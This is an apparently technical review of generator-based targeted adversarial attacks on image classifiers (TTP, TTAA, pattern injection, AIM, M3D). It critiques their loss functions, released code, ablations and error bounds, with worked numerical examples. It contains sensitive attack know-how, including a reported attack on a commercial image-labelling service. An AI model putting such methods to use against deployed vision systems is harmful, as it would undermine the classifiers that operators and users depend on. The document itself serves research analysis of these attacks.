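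In Weng and colleagues' experiments, fixed patterns, which can't exploit the source image at all, transferred less well than a generator that adapts to its input. With cross-entropy training on ImageNet photographs against ResNet-50, fixed patterns succeeded on 8.6% of images on average across three unseen models, compared with 12.7% for the generator. The two kinds of attack are also trained differently, so this isn't a clean test, but it suggests that ignoring the source image is not enough by itself to make an attack transfer well.

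Augmentation may instead help simply by providing more training. With two augmented copies per source image, the generator processes 60 images per step instead of 20, so a run of the same number of epochs without augmentation uses a third as many images, with less variety. The variety may not matter much, since generators trained on paintings transfer about as well as those trained on photographs, but nobody seems to have tested the effect of the extra images.

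Several experiments would help to separate these explanations:

- Rotate, crop and recolour the finished changed images from both kinds of generator, and measure how many the surrogate still assigns to the target class. If the authors are right, perturbations from the augmented training should survive better, with the largest improvement for hippopotamus and snowmobile and little for grey owl.
- Train a generator with the transformation moved to after the clipping, as in DIM. This rewards robust patterns directly, so on the authors' account it should transfer at least as well as TTP.
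- Train without augmentation on 150,000 source images instead of 50,000, in batches of 60. If this closes most of the gap, robustness to transformation has little to do with it.

The first experiment needs no training where both generators are available, so it would be the cheapest place to start.

### The neighbourhood-similarity loss

The other two losses don't measure how the images in a batch relate to one another. Naseer and colleagues call these relations local structure and add the third loss to account for them.

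Let u_i be the surrogate's logits on changed image i, ũ_j its logits on changed copy j, and v_i its logits on target-class image i. The loss uses two tables of cosine similarities, one for the changed images and one for the target class:

S^s_ij = cos(u_i, ũ_j)

S^t_ij = cos(v_i, v_j)

In the first table, entry (1, 1) is the similarity between a changed image and its own changed copy, while entry (1, 2) compares the same image with the changed copy of another picture. The second table contains no augmented copies, so its diagonal entries compare each goose photograph with itself and always equal 1. Naseer and colleagues justify this difference by what each batch contains. A source batch mixes many classes, so two pictures from it may have nothing in common, but a picture and its augmented copy belong together. A target batch contains a single class, so any two images in it count as neighbours.

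Softmax then turns each row into probabilities:

R_ij = exp(S_ij) / Σ_k exp(S_ik)

This gives R^s for the changed images and R^t for the target class. The loss is the two-way Kullback–Leibler divergence between matching rows, added over the batch:

L_sim = Σ_i Σ_j (R^s_ij − R^t_ij) log(R^s_ij / R^t_ij)

TTP's full loss is the plain sum of the three parts, with no weights to tune:

L_G = L + L_aug + L_sim

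In the paper's formulas, L and L_aug are averages over the batch while L_sim is a sum, so a larger batch would give the similarity loss more influence. *train.py* divides all three by the batch size. It also computes the similarity loss twice, once with the rotated copies and once with the other augmented copies.

### A batch of three

Suppose a batch has three goose photographs, and any two of them have a similarity of 0.8. The first row of the target table is (1, 0.8, 0.8). The exponentials are 2.718, 2.226 and 2.226, which sum to 7.169, so the row becomes about (0.379, 0.310, 0.310).

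Now suppose that each changed image closely resembles its own copy but not the others, so that the first row is (1, 0.2, 0.2). Softmax turns this into (0.527, 0.237, 0.237), and the two-way divergence from the target row is about 0.09. The loss trains the generator to narrow the gap between 1 and 0.2, for example by making the surrogate's responses to different changed images more alike.

The generator could overshoot and make every response identical. All the similarities would then be 1, and the row would become (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The table below compares this collapsed row with some others.

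| Similarities for one changed image | Row after softmax | Divergence from the target row |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.527, 0.237, 0.237) | 0.089 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 0.009 |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 0.009 |
| (0.4, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.379, 0.310, 0.310) | 0 |

The similarity loss is only about a tenth as large for complete collapse as for the spread-out batch. This matters because the distribution-matching loss already favours a single response for every source image, and the similarity loss is the only part of TTP that could counteract that. The relative difference is even larger in a batch of 20 with the same similarities, where the loss per row is about 0.002 for collapse and about 0.027 for the spread-out batch.

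When a batch collapses so that all its responses point in the same direction, the gradient of the similarity loss is zero. Every entry in the table is then at the maximum cosine similarity, where a small change in either vector has no first-order effect. Close to collapse, the gradient is small. The loss is therefore slightly worse for a collapsed batch, but its gradient does almost nothing to move the generator away from collapse.

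Part of the reason is that cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so no probability in a row can be more than e² ≈ 7.4 times another. Dividing the similarities by a small number before applying softmax, which the printed loss does not do, would make the probabilities differ more. With a divisor of 0.1, the target row becomes about (0.787, 0.107, 0.107), and the loss for the collapsed row rises from 0.009 to 0.91. The gradient would still be zero at exact collapse, but it would be much larger nearby.

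### What the loss can match

The last row of the table shows a more basic limitation. Adding the same constant c to every entry in a row has no effect after softmax, because the factor exp(c) cancels:

exp(S_ij + c) / Σ_k exp(S_ik + c) = exp(S_ij) / Σ_k exp(S_ik)

The row (0.4, 0.2, 0.2) is the target row with 0.6 subtracted from each entry, so the loss is zero. Yet the two batches are different. Any two goose photographs have a similarity of 0.8, while two different changed images have a similarity of only 0.2, and a changed image and its own copy have only 0.4. A low similarity loss therefore means only that the gap between "own copy" and "other images" is about the same in both batches, not that the changed images form as tight a group as the target-class images.

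The random pairing limits the loss further. Suppose half the goose photographs show birds on water and half show birds in flight, with a similarity of 0.9 within each half and 0.3 between them. One batch might give a first row of (1, 0.9, 0.3), and another (1, 0.3, 0.9). The generator receives no information about which geese are in the batch or their order, so it can't reliably match the row for a given batch.

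As with the distribution-matching loss, the generator can at best minimise the average loss over all possible batches. The loss is convex in the changed-image row, and shuffling the other goose images leaves the average unchanged, so the best row has the same value in every position except the image's own. Only the gap between the image's own entry and the rest can vary. The two groups of geese affect the size of this gap, but the loss does not reward the generator for forming two groups of its own.

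The generator could also produce the right gap without varying the predicted class probabilities. The similarity loss uses logits, and adding a constant to all of an image's logits changes the direction of the logit vector but not its softmax. For example, (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1) give the same probabilities, but their cosine similarity is 0.956. If each changed image shared such an offset with its own copy but not with other images, the similarities would differ even though the surrogate predicted the same probabilities for all of them.

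In the form Naseer and colleagues give, the loss aligns at most one average contrast, which is much less than the alignment of local structure between the two sets of images that they describe. It could still be a useful extra training signal, since it discourages responses that vary a lot between source images.

### The similarity loss in the released code

The training code weakens this loss even more. Instead of dividing each dot product by the lengths of its own two vectors, *train.py* appears to divide every dot product in the table by the same number:

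‖v_1‖² + ‖v_2‖² + … + ‖v_N‖²

The cause is a single line of PyTorch code. For a batch of 20 images, *torch.linalg.norm* returns a list of 20 lengths, one per image. The script then calls *torch.t*, which is meant to transpose the second copy of this list but leaves a one-dimensional list unchanged. As a result, *torch.matmul* returns a single number, the dot product of the two lists, instead of the 20-by-20 table of products that the formula requires. The same error occurs for the changed images.

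If the logit vectors have similar lengths, each entry is about a twentieth of the true cosine. The target row (1, 0.8, 0.8, …) becomes roughly (0.05, 0.04, 0.04, …), and softmax makes it almost uniform, with 0.0505 in the first position and 0.0500 in the others. In a batch of 20, the spread-out changed images from the earlier example, with similarities of 0.2, should give a loss of about 0.027 per row. With the script's division, the loss is about 0.00004, some 600 times smaller, and the gradient shrinks by a similar factor. By comparison, the distribution-matching loss in the three-class example was never below 0.21.

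So a generator trained with this script is effectively trained without the similarity loss. The published results may not have the same problem, because researchers often rewrite code before releasing it. But if Naseer and colleagues used this line in their experiments, any improvement they saw from adding the similarity loss was probably ordinary variation between training runs. Replacing the line with a proper table of products and training again would show whether the loss has any effect.

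### Adding one component at a time

Naseer and colleagues tested the contribution of each component with ResNet50 as the surrogate and the stylised VGG16 as the unseen model. They chose this pair because it is much harder than transfer to an ordinary VGG16. The test used the same ten target classes and a budget of 16, and added the components in a fixed order:

1. The distribution-matching loss alone more than doubled the transfer of GAP and CDA.
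2. Blurring the generator's output improved it further.
3. The augmentation loss produced what they call a significant jump.
4. The neighbourhood-similarity loss added a further improvement.

The paper shows the size of each step only in a bar chart, but the per-class results give a rough idea of the scale because they cover the same pair of models. Their average was 17.8% without augmentation and 30.3% with it. If the 17.8% came from the distribution-matching loss with the blur, then that loss alone scored no more than 17.8%, and GAP and CDA must have scored less than half that, or below 8.9%. Unless replacing cross-entropy much more than doubled the score, it added about 9 points at most, while the augmented copies, possibly helped by the similarity loss, added 12.5.

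At least on this pair, augmentation could therefore be the main source of TTP's advantage, rather than distribution matching. GAP and CDA had neither the blur nor the augmented copies, so TTP's lead over them in the headline comparisons reflects all of its components, not only its way of comparing outputs.

Augmentation doesn't require a distribution-matching loss. An attacker could also pass augmented copies through GAP's generator and apply cross-entropy to the target label. The ablation doesn't test this combination, and it adds the components in only one order, so it can't show whether augmentation would help cross-entropy as much as it helps TTP. If it did, most of the second half of TTP's improvement would be available to any generator.

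Cross-entropy is also a fairly weak baseline for a ResNet-50 surrogate. Weng and colleagues tried a margin loss, which uses only the target label, not target-class images, and raises the target logit until it exceeds the highest other logit by a set amount. With a budget of 10 and no augmentation, its average success on their three unseen models was 21.5%, against 12.7% for cross-entropy. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, the margin loss did worse than cross-entropy (0.7% against 1.6%), so it isn't a general improvement. Still, the ResNet-50 result shows that a different loss can raise transfer substantially without matching the target class's outputs.

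Weng and colleagues describe TTP's three losses in their survey but did not include them in these tests. A fair comparison would train the same generator with cross-entropy, the margin loss and TTP's distribution-matching loss, using the same blur and augmented copies each time, and repeat each run several times. This would take fairly little work compared with the original experiments, since the blur is already an optional setting in *train.py* and the other losses take only a few lines.

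## Learning the target class from intermediate features and prototypes

All three of TTP's losses use the surrogate's final layer, which reduces each picture to 1,000 numbers. For a goose photograph from its training set, the surrogate usually assigns nearly all the probability to "goose", so the output contains little information about what the bird looks like. Layers in the middle of the network keep much more. In VGG-19, for example, the last convolution layer before the third pooling step produces a block of numbers called a feature map, with 256 channels on a 56×56 grid, or about 800,000 numbers per picture.

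Two generators from 2023 use this extra information. TTAA adds a loss on a middle layer of the surrogate, while the pattern-injection generator stores statistics of target-class features internally.

### Why middle layers may transfer better

A richer description of the target class helps only if unseen models compute similar features. Nakka and Salzmann (2021) looked for such features in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*. They created images that strongly activate individual filters in several networks and compared the images only by eye. Early filters responded to colours and edges, and late filters to objects, in ways that depended on the task. Middle filters responded to textures, which looked similar across networks.

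They then trained an untargeted generator to move the surrogate's middle-layer features as far as possible from their original values. With a budget of 10, it changed the label of 86.8% of images on unseen models, averaged over five surrogates, compared with 76.5% for CDA. This supports the idea of shared features, but an untargeted attack only has to disrupt them, while a targeted attack has to produce features that another model also classifies as a goose.

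Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) tested a targeted, per-image attack in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*. For each of the ten target classes that TTP later used, they trained small networks to recognise the class from the features at a single layer of a frozen surrogate. The attack then altered an image until the small network assigned a high probability to the target class.

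Attacks on middle layers transferred best, and each surrogate's best layer was the same for every model attacked. Across all 1,000 classes, the best version succeeded on 30.9% of images when transferred from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, compared with 2.2% for an attack on the output. But with VGG-19 as the surrogate, even the best layer averaged only 2.3% on the ten classes. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that class concepts have not yet formed in early layers, while late layers process them in ways specific to one network.

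The model's output is still useful in an attack on intermediate features. Inkawhich and colleagues extended the attack in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability* (2020). In transfers from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, a single middle layer gave 19.4% success, and adding cross-entropy at the output raised this to 40.3%. Five middle layers plus the output reached 57.9%. Attacking the output alone gave 3.0%, but all these attacks ran for only 10 steps, which is too few for a fair test of the output-only attack.

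Attacks that use a model's intermediate features can transfer much better than attacks on its logits, but they don't always. In a 2026 review by Wang and colleagues, an attack that mixes in features from clean images (CFM) succeeded 32.4% of the time, averaged over the 12 models and defences other than the ResNet-50 surrogate. An attack that only raises the target logit succeeded 11.2% of the time, and FFT, which fine-tunes the image in a middle layer's feature space, succeeded 6.3% of the time. These results are more mixed than the review's conclusion that attacks on intermediate features "consistently" outperform attacks on logits.

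### How TTAA works

TTAA (Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack) comes from the team of Zhibo Wang, who is not the Wang of the 2026 review. The team argues that a loss on labels alone leaves too much of the original class in the image, while a loss on features alone is too weakly tied to the target label. TTAA therefore uses both. A training step goes as follows:

1. The generator takes a source image and outputs a perturbation.
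2. Random perturbation dropping sets several squares of the perturbation to zero. The rest is added to the image, within a budget of 16.
3. The frozen surrogate processes the changed images and a batch of target-class images. For each, it gives class probabilities and a feature map from one chosen middle layer.
4. A small network with four convolution layers, the feature discriminator D, estimates the probability that each feature map comes from a real target-class image.
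5. The generator's weights change to reduce its loss.
6. The discriminator's weights change to reduce its own loss.

Write r′_i for the feature map of changed image i and r_i for that of target-class image i. The generator minimises

L_G = L − Σ_i log D(r′_i)

where L, the label loss, is TTP's distribution-matching loss. The second term is small when the discriminator mistakes changed images for real ones. The discriminator minimises

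L_D = −Σ_i log(1 − D(r′_i)) − Σ_i log D(r_i)

which trains it to output 0 for changed images and 1 for target-class images.

This version of L_D follows the paper's algorithm and its description in words. The paper's expanded formula swaps the two terms, with log D(r′_i) for the changed images and log(1 − D(r_i)) for the real ones. A discriminator trained on that formula would give high scores to changed images and low scores to real goose images, so the generator would learn to produce features unlike a goose's. The swap is almost certainly a printing error, so anyone reimplementing TTAA should use the version in the algorithm.

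### A real comparison of distributions

TTAA's feature discriminator learns during training, as in an ordinary GAN, and this changes what the loss rewards. By the standard GAN result, the best possible discriminator for a given generator is

D(r) = p_target(r) / (p_target(r) + p_changed(r))

where p_target and p_changed measure how common the feature map r is among target-class images and changed images.

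Suppose half the goose photographs show birds on water and half show birds in flight, and every changed image produces "water" features. In equal batches of real and changed images, a third of the water feature maps are real, so D gives them 1/3 and the generator's feature loss is log 3, or about 1.10 per image. Flight features are always real, so D scores them near 1, and an image that switched to them would have a loss near zero. Switching some images therefore lowers the generator's average loss. Once the split is even, D is 1/2 everywhere, the loss is 0.69, and switching more images no longer lowers it.

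TTAA's feature loss can therefore reward variety, unlike TTP's distribution-matching loss, so it comes closer to matching a distribution in the usual sense. In practice the match will be imperfect, because the discriminator gets only one update per step and the small perturbation budget leaves traces of the original picture that the discriminator can detect. The label loss also favours a single output.

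The feature discriminator resembles the small networks of Inkawhich and colleagues, but they trained theirs once, on clean images of all classes. TTAA's discriminator has to separate goose photographs from the generator's current output, and it can use any difference between them, including differences that have nothing to do with geese.

### Random perturbation dropping

A generator may concentrate its perturbation in one part of the picture. Wang's team expects this to weaken transfer, so during training they multiply the perturbation δ by a random mask M of zeros and ones:

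x′ = x + M × δ

The paper calls this matrix multiplication, but the description only makes sense if each mask value multiplies the perturbation at the same pixel. The mask removes whole squares, and the generator uses no mask at test time.

Suppose the mask removes each square independently with a 20% chance. If the generator puts a goose head in only one square, 20% of the changed images lose it, but if it puts one in each of three squares, only 0.8% lose all three. Training with the mask therefore favors repeating target-class patterns across the picture, and the paper's examples do show denser perturbations after this training. The repetition could help with unseen models that rely on different parts of an image, though the paper doesn't test this.

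### Choosing the layer, and the ablation

Wang's team trained generators with features from different layers of VGG-19 and ResNet-50 and measured each one's targeted success on six other models. They then chose the 17th layer of VGG-19, out of a range up to 33, and the 4th layer of ResNet-50, out of 9. They used the 5th layer for DenseNet-121.

The models in this layer study also appear in the main results. Their responses helped to choose the layer, so they were not completely unseen. A real attacker without access to them couldn't choose the layer this way. The effect may be small, since both Inkawhich and colleagues and Nakka and Salzmann found that the best layer hardly depends on the model under attack. Inkawhich and colleagues' follow-up shows a cleaner method, choosing layers with one pair of available models and keeping them for all the others.

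The ablation covers three pairs of surrogate and unseen model. The label loss alone transferred worst, adding the feature loss improved transfer substantially, and random perturbation dropping improved it further. The ablation probably used paintings as source images, because the chart's scale stops at 80% and full TTAA scored above 80% on all three pairs when trained on photographs. No run used the feature loss alone, so the ablation supports adding the feature loss to the label loss but doesn't show that the label loss is still necessary. It also doesn't test whether a fixed discriminator, as in Inkawhich and colleagues' attack, would work as well as one that keeps learning.

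### TTAA's results on three target classes

The main test used three target classes, great grey owl, goose and French bulldog, with 1,300 images of each. Wang's team trained on 50,000 source images for 60 epochs, which put 3 million images through the generator, the same number as for TTP. They tested on 10,000 other images. The example command in the official code, wanggroupAI's *Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack(TTAA)*, takes one folder of target images and one feature layer, so each run trains a generator for a single class.

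The source and test images were ImageNet photographs in one version and paintings in the other. The table shows each surrogate's average success over six unseen models. DRA+PGD is a per-image attack that first adjusts the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of real images.

| Surrogate | TTAA, photographs | DRA+PGD, photographs | TTAA, paintings |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 76.0% | **77.5%** | 42.5% |
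| ResNet-50 | **82.1%** | 71.1% | 68.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | **70.7%** | 68.4% | 61.5% |

On photographs, TTAA had the highest success rate in 14 of the 18 pairings and DRA+PGD in the other four. The largest gap was from VGG-19 to SqueezeNet, a very small network, where DRA+PGD scored 75.0% and TTAA 31.7%. The other three pairings where DRA+PGD led were DenseNet-121 to SqueezeNet, ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, and DenseNet-121 to ResNet-152.

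TTAA's best-known figure, 95.13% from VGG-19 to DenseNet-121, fell to 39.12% when the source images were paintings, below TTP's 42.54% in the same test. This may be partly because the discriminator can tell changed paintings from target-class images by whether they look painted, which gives the generator little guidance about geese. But this can't fully explain the drop, because with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, success on VGG-16 was the same for paintings as for photographs, at about 73%.

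Three classes are also a small sample, and all three are animals. In Naseer and colleagues' test of transfer from ResNet50 to VGG16, TTP averaged 68.2% on these three classes and 78.8% on all ten classes tested. The three may be harder than average, at least for TTP, so TTAA's scores could be higher or lower on a broader set.

### Pattern injection: a prototype inside the generator

*Dynamic Generative Targeted Attacks with Pattern Injection* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) keeps TTP's three losses and its blur but changes the generator in two ways.

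The first change makes some of the generator's weights depend on the input. An ordinary convolution layer applies the same kernel W, a small grid of weights, to every picture. The new layer adds a mixture of N extra kernels:

output = conv(X; W + α_1 W_1 + … + α_N W_N)

Here X is the layer's input. All the kernels are learned, but the layer uses cross-attention to compute the mixing weights α separately for each image, so images of a teapot and a church can go through different mixtures of the kernels. Each extra kernel has a learned query, which the layer compares with the features at every position in X to produce a weighted average of those features. The layer then averages the result to get a single number, α_i.

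The second change adds a prototype of the target class. During training, target-class images also pass through the generator, which never happens in TTP. From their features, the generator extracts a scale γ_t and a shift β_t, and uses them to normalise the features of the source images:

AdaCN(X) = γ_t (X − μ(X)) / σ(X) + β_t

where μ(X) and σ(X) are the mean and standard deviation of X. For example, a channel with values (2, 4, 6) has mean 4 and standard deviation 1.63, so it first becomes (−1.22, 0, 1.22). If the target class gives γ_t = 3 and β_t = 10, the result is (6.33, 10, 13.67). The positions of high and low values still come from the source image, but their average and spread come from the target class. Similar layers are common in style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another.

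A running average stores the prototype as training goes on:

p_running ← λ p_t + (1 − λ) p_running

where p_t is the pair (γ_t, β_t) from the current batch and λ sets how quickly the average changes. At test time, the generator uses the stored values and needs no target-class images.

Since the stored values don't change after training, AdaCN works like an ordinary normalisation layer with a constant scale and shift. A generator for one class could in principle learn suitable constants directly from the loss, without processing any goose photographs. The prototype may still make training easier, but it doesn't let the finished generator do anything that a generator with learned constants couldn't.

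The prototype also weakens the earlier argument that random pairing leads to one compromise response, because it gives this generator some information about the current target-class images during training. If the generator extracts a separate prototype for each photograph, it could partly adapt its output to the partner. It would lose this advantage at test time, when every image gets the same stored prototype.

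### The two-Gaussian theorem

Feng and colleagues describe their theoretical analysis as a guarantee that pattern injection works. It covers a simple problem with two classes, source and target, whose data follow normal distributions with means μ_s and μ_t and diagonal covariances Σ_s and Σ_t, so the features vary independently. The proof in their supplement also assumes that the two classes are equally common and that the classifier picks the more likely one. The budget limits the perturbation's Euclidean length, not the largest change at any pixel.

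The proof first multiplies the source data by A, a diagonal matrix of the ratios σ_t/σ_s, so that both classes have the same spread. It then finds the perturbation that moves a source point x furthest towards the target class:

δ = C_1 [A(x − μ_s) + μ_t] − C_2 x

with C_1 = Σ_t⁻¹A⁻¹/(2λ) and C_2 = Σ_t⁻¹/(2λ), where λ is now a constant set by the budget. The bracket has the same form as AdaCN: it subtracts the source mean, rescales, and adds the target mean. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence for injecting target-class patterns.

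However, C_1A equals C_2, so the two terms containing x cancel:

δ = C_1 (μ_t − Aμ_s)

The best perturbation is the same for every source image. Suppose there is one feature, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the source class, and mean 4 and standard deviation 2 in the target class. Then A = 2, and setting 2λ = 1 gives C_1 = 0.125 and C_2 = 0.25. The formula gives 0.125 × 6 − 0.25 = 0.5 for x = 1, and 0.125 × 10 − 0.75 = 0.5 for x = 3.

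So the theorem favours one fixed pattern per target class rather than a generator that chooses its kernels separately for each picture. Limiting each pixel value would lead to the same conclusion, because the best perturbation would still depend only on the two classes. In Weng and colleagues' experiments, however, fixed patterns transferred less well than a generator that adapts to its input, so the simple problem seems to leave out something important.

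The rescaling also requires knowing each point's class before the classifier has decided it, because A is applied only to source data. When two normal distributions have different spreads, the real boundary between them is usually curved, and the best direction can then depend on where x starts, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### Pattern injection compared with TTP

Feng and colleagues trained generators for eight target classes and tested them on 1,000 images with a perturbation budget of 16. The table gives average success on six unseen models. C-GSP is a conditional generator, so one network can serve several target classes.

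| Surrogate | CDA | TTP | C-GSP | Pattern injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 45.1% | 31.1% | 51.1% | **52.8%** |
| ResNet-152 | 40.7% | 60.1% | 47.0% | **65.4%** |
| VGG-16 | 7.6% | 22.5% | 13.2% | **25.8%** |

Pattern injection led in 16 of the 18 pairings. Both exceptions were on Inception-ResNet-v2, where C-GSP beat it by 66.6% to 55.0% with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, and TTP beat it by a tenth of a point with VGG-16. Its lead over TTP varies from 3 to 22 points. The lead is largest with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, where TTP did worse than CDA, a method it was meant to improve on, so that gap may be due more to TTP's difficulties with Inception-v3 than to prototypes.

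The supplement repeats the comparison under TTP's own conditions, with ten target classes and 49,950 images. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, pattern injection led by an average of 2.02 points across three unseen models. A lead that small could come from variation between training runs.

Feng and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service. Their images succeeded 37.5% of the time with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, against 7.7% to 9.5% for four per-image attacks. An attack counted as successful if the target or a similar label appeared among the service's top ten labels. For the grey owl, "bird" and "beak" counted as similar. They didn't run TTP in this test, so the test doesn't show whether the new generator design caused the higher success rate.

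The ablation also doesn't show where the improvement over TTP comes from, because no run removes the prototype or the input-dependent kernels. The improvement could come from either one, or from differences in training. The ablation varies the number of extra kernels and the number of target-class images. Using more than four extra kernels helps little, and success rises as target-class images are added, up to 1,000.

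The gain from more target-class images is interesting, though, because TTP's distribution-matching loss uses them only to estimate two average outputs. Fifty photographs may give poor estimates of those averages, a poor prototype, or both. Running the same test on TTP's original generator would help separate the two effects.

### AIM: guidance from an extra image

*AIM* (2025) also puts target-class information inside the generator, but takes it from an additional image, called the guiding image. A semantic injection module extracts information from the guiding image and feeds it into the generator while the generator processes the source image. For a targeted attack, the guiding image shows the target class.

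*AIM* trains a separate generator for each of three classes, so it belongs with the single-target methods even though the attacker could change the guiding image. Training fixes the target class, and the guiding image adds detail about that class.

*AIM* also compares losses on the logits with losses on a middle layer, and finds that the middle-layer loss works better when used alone. This result for a generator agrees with the earlier evidence for intermediate features from per-image attacks.

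The paper reports better targeted transfer than earlier methods, including TTP. Wang and colleagues found that TTP did better when they ran both with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, averaging 36.6% to *AIM*'s 28.7% on seven unseen models without defences. *AIM* was ahead only on two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. It scored 12.2% to TTP's 8.0% on ViT, and 12.8% to 12.6% on PiT.

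Wang and colleagues nevertheless recommend injecting target-class semantics and combining label-level with feature-level information. Their comparison of generators gives little support for either recommendation, because *AIM* had the lowest average of the three methods they tested, and they did not test TTAA or the pattern-injection generator.

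## Disagreement between surrogate models

TTP, TTAA and the pattern-injection generator each train against a single surrogate with frozen weights, so the generator can come to rely on details that matter only to that surrogate. M3D, which Zhao, Chu and colleagues introduced in 2023 in *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, uses two surrogates and keeps training them to disagree about the changed images. (The lead author is Anqi Zhao, not the Zhao of *On Success and Simplicity*.)

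Model discrepancy is the average distance between two classifiers' outputs on the same images. Write p(x) and s(x) for the softmax outputs of the two surrogates on an image x, and E for the average over a batch. M3D uses the ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences:

L_d = E[ Σ_j |p_j(x′) − s_j(x′)| ]

It is 0 when the surrogates agree exactly and 2 when they put all their probability on different classes.

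The idea comes from domain adaptation, where a classifier trained on one kind of picture must work on another kind without new labels. *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017) trains two classifiers to disagree on the unlabelled pictures, then trains a shared feature network to remove the disagreement. M3D replaces the feature network with a perturbation generator.

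### One round of training

M3D has two more losses, both ordinary cross-entropy. The attack loss uses the target label t on changed images, and the clean loss uses the correct label y on unchanged ones:

L_a = E[ −log p_t(x′) − log s_t(x′) ]

L_c = E[ −log p_y(x) − log s_y(x) ]

Each round goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of source images with their correct labels.
2. Run the images through the generator, then blur and clip the results as in TTP.
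3. Pass the changed images through both surrogates.
4. Update the generator to reduce L_a + L_d, with the surrogates fixed.
5. Pass the clean images through both surrogates.
6. Update the surrogates to reduce L_c − L_d, with the generator fixed.

The last step trains the surrogates to give different outputs for changed images while still classifying clean ones correctly. Suppose the classes are goose, swan and teapot, and the two surrogates output (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and (0.85, 0.10, 0.05) for a changed teapot. The discrepancy is 0.10 and the attack loss is 0.27. If further surrogate training moves the outputs to (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) and (0.30, 0.10, 0.60), the discrepancy rises to 1.30 and the attack loss to 1.26. The generator now has to find a change that makes both surrogates classify the teapot as a goose.

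The clean loss needs labelled images from all classes. Anqi Zhao's team used 49,950 from the ImageNet training set. TTP needs no such labels, but it needs target-class images. M3D uses the target class only as a label when training the generator.

Both surrogates have the same architecture and start from the same pretrained weights. The team first fine-tunes one of them, for a few steps according to the paper's supplement and for a single batch according to the official code page. Without some initial difference, the discrepancy would be zero and give no gradient, and the clean images would change both surrogates in the same way, so they would stay identical apart from random effects such as dropout.

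The scale of the discrepancy is also worth checking when reimplementing M3D. *Gotta Adapt 'Em All* (2018) describes the original domain-adaptation method as averaging the absolute differences over classes rather than summing them. With 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average can't exceed 0.002, so it would have very little influence next to a cross-entropy of 1 or more.

### Deriving the error bound

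Anqi Zhao's team motivates M3D with an upper bound on how often the attack fails on an unseen model. The derivation is easiest to follow using only each classifier's top label. Let err(h) be the share of changed images that classifier h does not assign to the target class, and let dis(h, h′) be the share on which h and h′ give different labels. Let h_s be a surrogate, h_u an unseen model, and H a set of accurate classifiers that contains both.

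The derivation starts from the triangle inequality. If the unseen model doesn't label an image "goose", then either the surrogate doesn't either, or the two models disagree. Therefore

err(h_u) ≤ err(h_s) + dis(h_s, h_u)

The attacker can't measure the last term without the unseen model, but it can't be larger than the largest disagreement between any two classifiers in H:

err(h_u) ≤ err(h_s) + max over h, h′ in H of dis(h, h′)

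These are averages over all possible changed images, while an attacker has only a sample of n. Replacing both terms with sample averages, marked by hats, adds a correction Ω:

err(h_u) ≤ êrr(h_s) + max over h, h′ in H of dîs(h, h′) + Ω

Ω = 2R(H) + 2R(H, H) + 2√( log(2/δ) / 2n )

Here δ is the allowed chance that a sample is misleading, and R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a set can fit random labels on n images. R(H) covers single classifiers and R(H, H) covers the disagreements between pairs. (The supplement states that the bound holds with probability 1 − δ, but its proof uses a 1 − δ result twice, which by the usual argument gives 1 − 2δ.)

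Most earlier attacks reduce only the first term, the error on the surrogate. M3D is meant to reduce the second term as well, using its two surrogates to approximate the pair of models that disagrees most.

### Testing the premises

The triangle inequality holds for label disagreement and for the ℓ1 distance, but not for cross-entropy, which M3D uses for its attack loss. For example, with two classes and the target listed first, a surrogate might output (0.5, 0.5) and an unseen model (0.01, 0.99). The cross-entropy to the target label is then 0.69 for the surrogate and 4.61 for the unseen model. The triangle inequality would require 4.61 to be no more than 0.69 plus the cross-entropy between the two outputs. That cross-entropy is 2.31 in one order and 0.69 in the other, so the sum is at most 3.00.

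Using half the ℓ1 distance throughout the derivation repairs this gap. Half the ℓ1 distance between an output p and the target label is 1 − p_t, which is never more than −log p_t, so a low cross-entropy guarantees a low ℓ1 distance.

The correction Ω can be too large to neglect, although Anqi Zhao's team calls it a minor term that the optimisation can usually ignore. With 49,950 images and δ = 0.05, its last part is about 0.012. But if the classifiers in H are flexible enough to fit any labels on the changed images, 2R(H) alone is about 1, which pushes the bound on the error rate above 100% and makes it useless. The proof also treats the changed images as a fresh random sample, although the generator was trained on the source images they were made from. An attacker would need held-out images to apply the proof properly.

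Anqi Zhao's team defines H as the set of all classifiers that perform well on the task, so it includes any accurate unseen model. But a classifier can be accurate on clean photographs and respond to changed ones in almost any way. If H includes a model that keeps the original labels, as adversarially trained networks mostly do, that model disagrees with a fooled surrogate on nearly every image, so the largest disagreement is close to 100%. Removing such models from H makes the bound smaller, but it no longer covers them.

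Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, similarly criticize the domain-adaptation bounds that inspired this one. Those bounds are usually too loose to be informative, and they are often intractable to evaluate because this requires searching over all pairs of classifiers. Their method fixes the classifier whose error they want to bound and searches only for the other. The same change would help here because an attacker knows h_s, so the second step needs only the largest disagreement between h_s and any classifier in H.

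Even then, M3D doesn't find the maximum. The disagreement between any two networks is only a lower bound on the largest disagreement in the set, and M3D's two networks share an architecture and nearly all their initial weights. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, note that underestimating the maximum makes an upper bound look tighter than it is and may make it invalid. They also prove that two existing losses for maximising disagreement can miss the true maximum even with unlimited data and model capacity. M3D's ℓ1 loss is not one of the two, but the M3D paper doesn't show that it avoids the problem.

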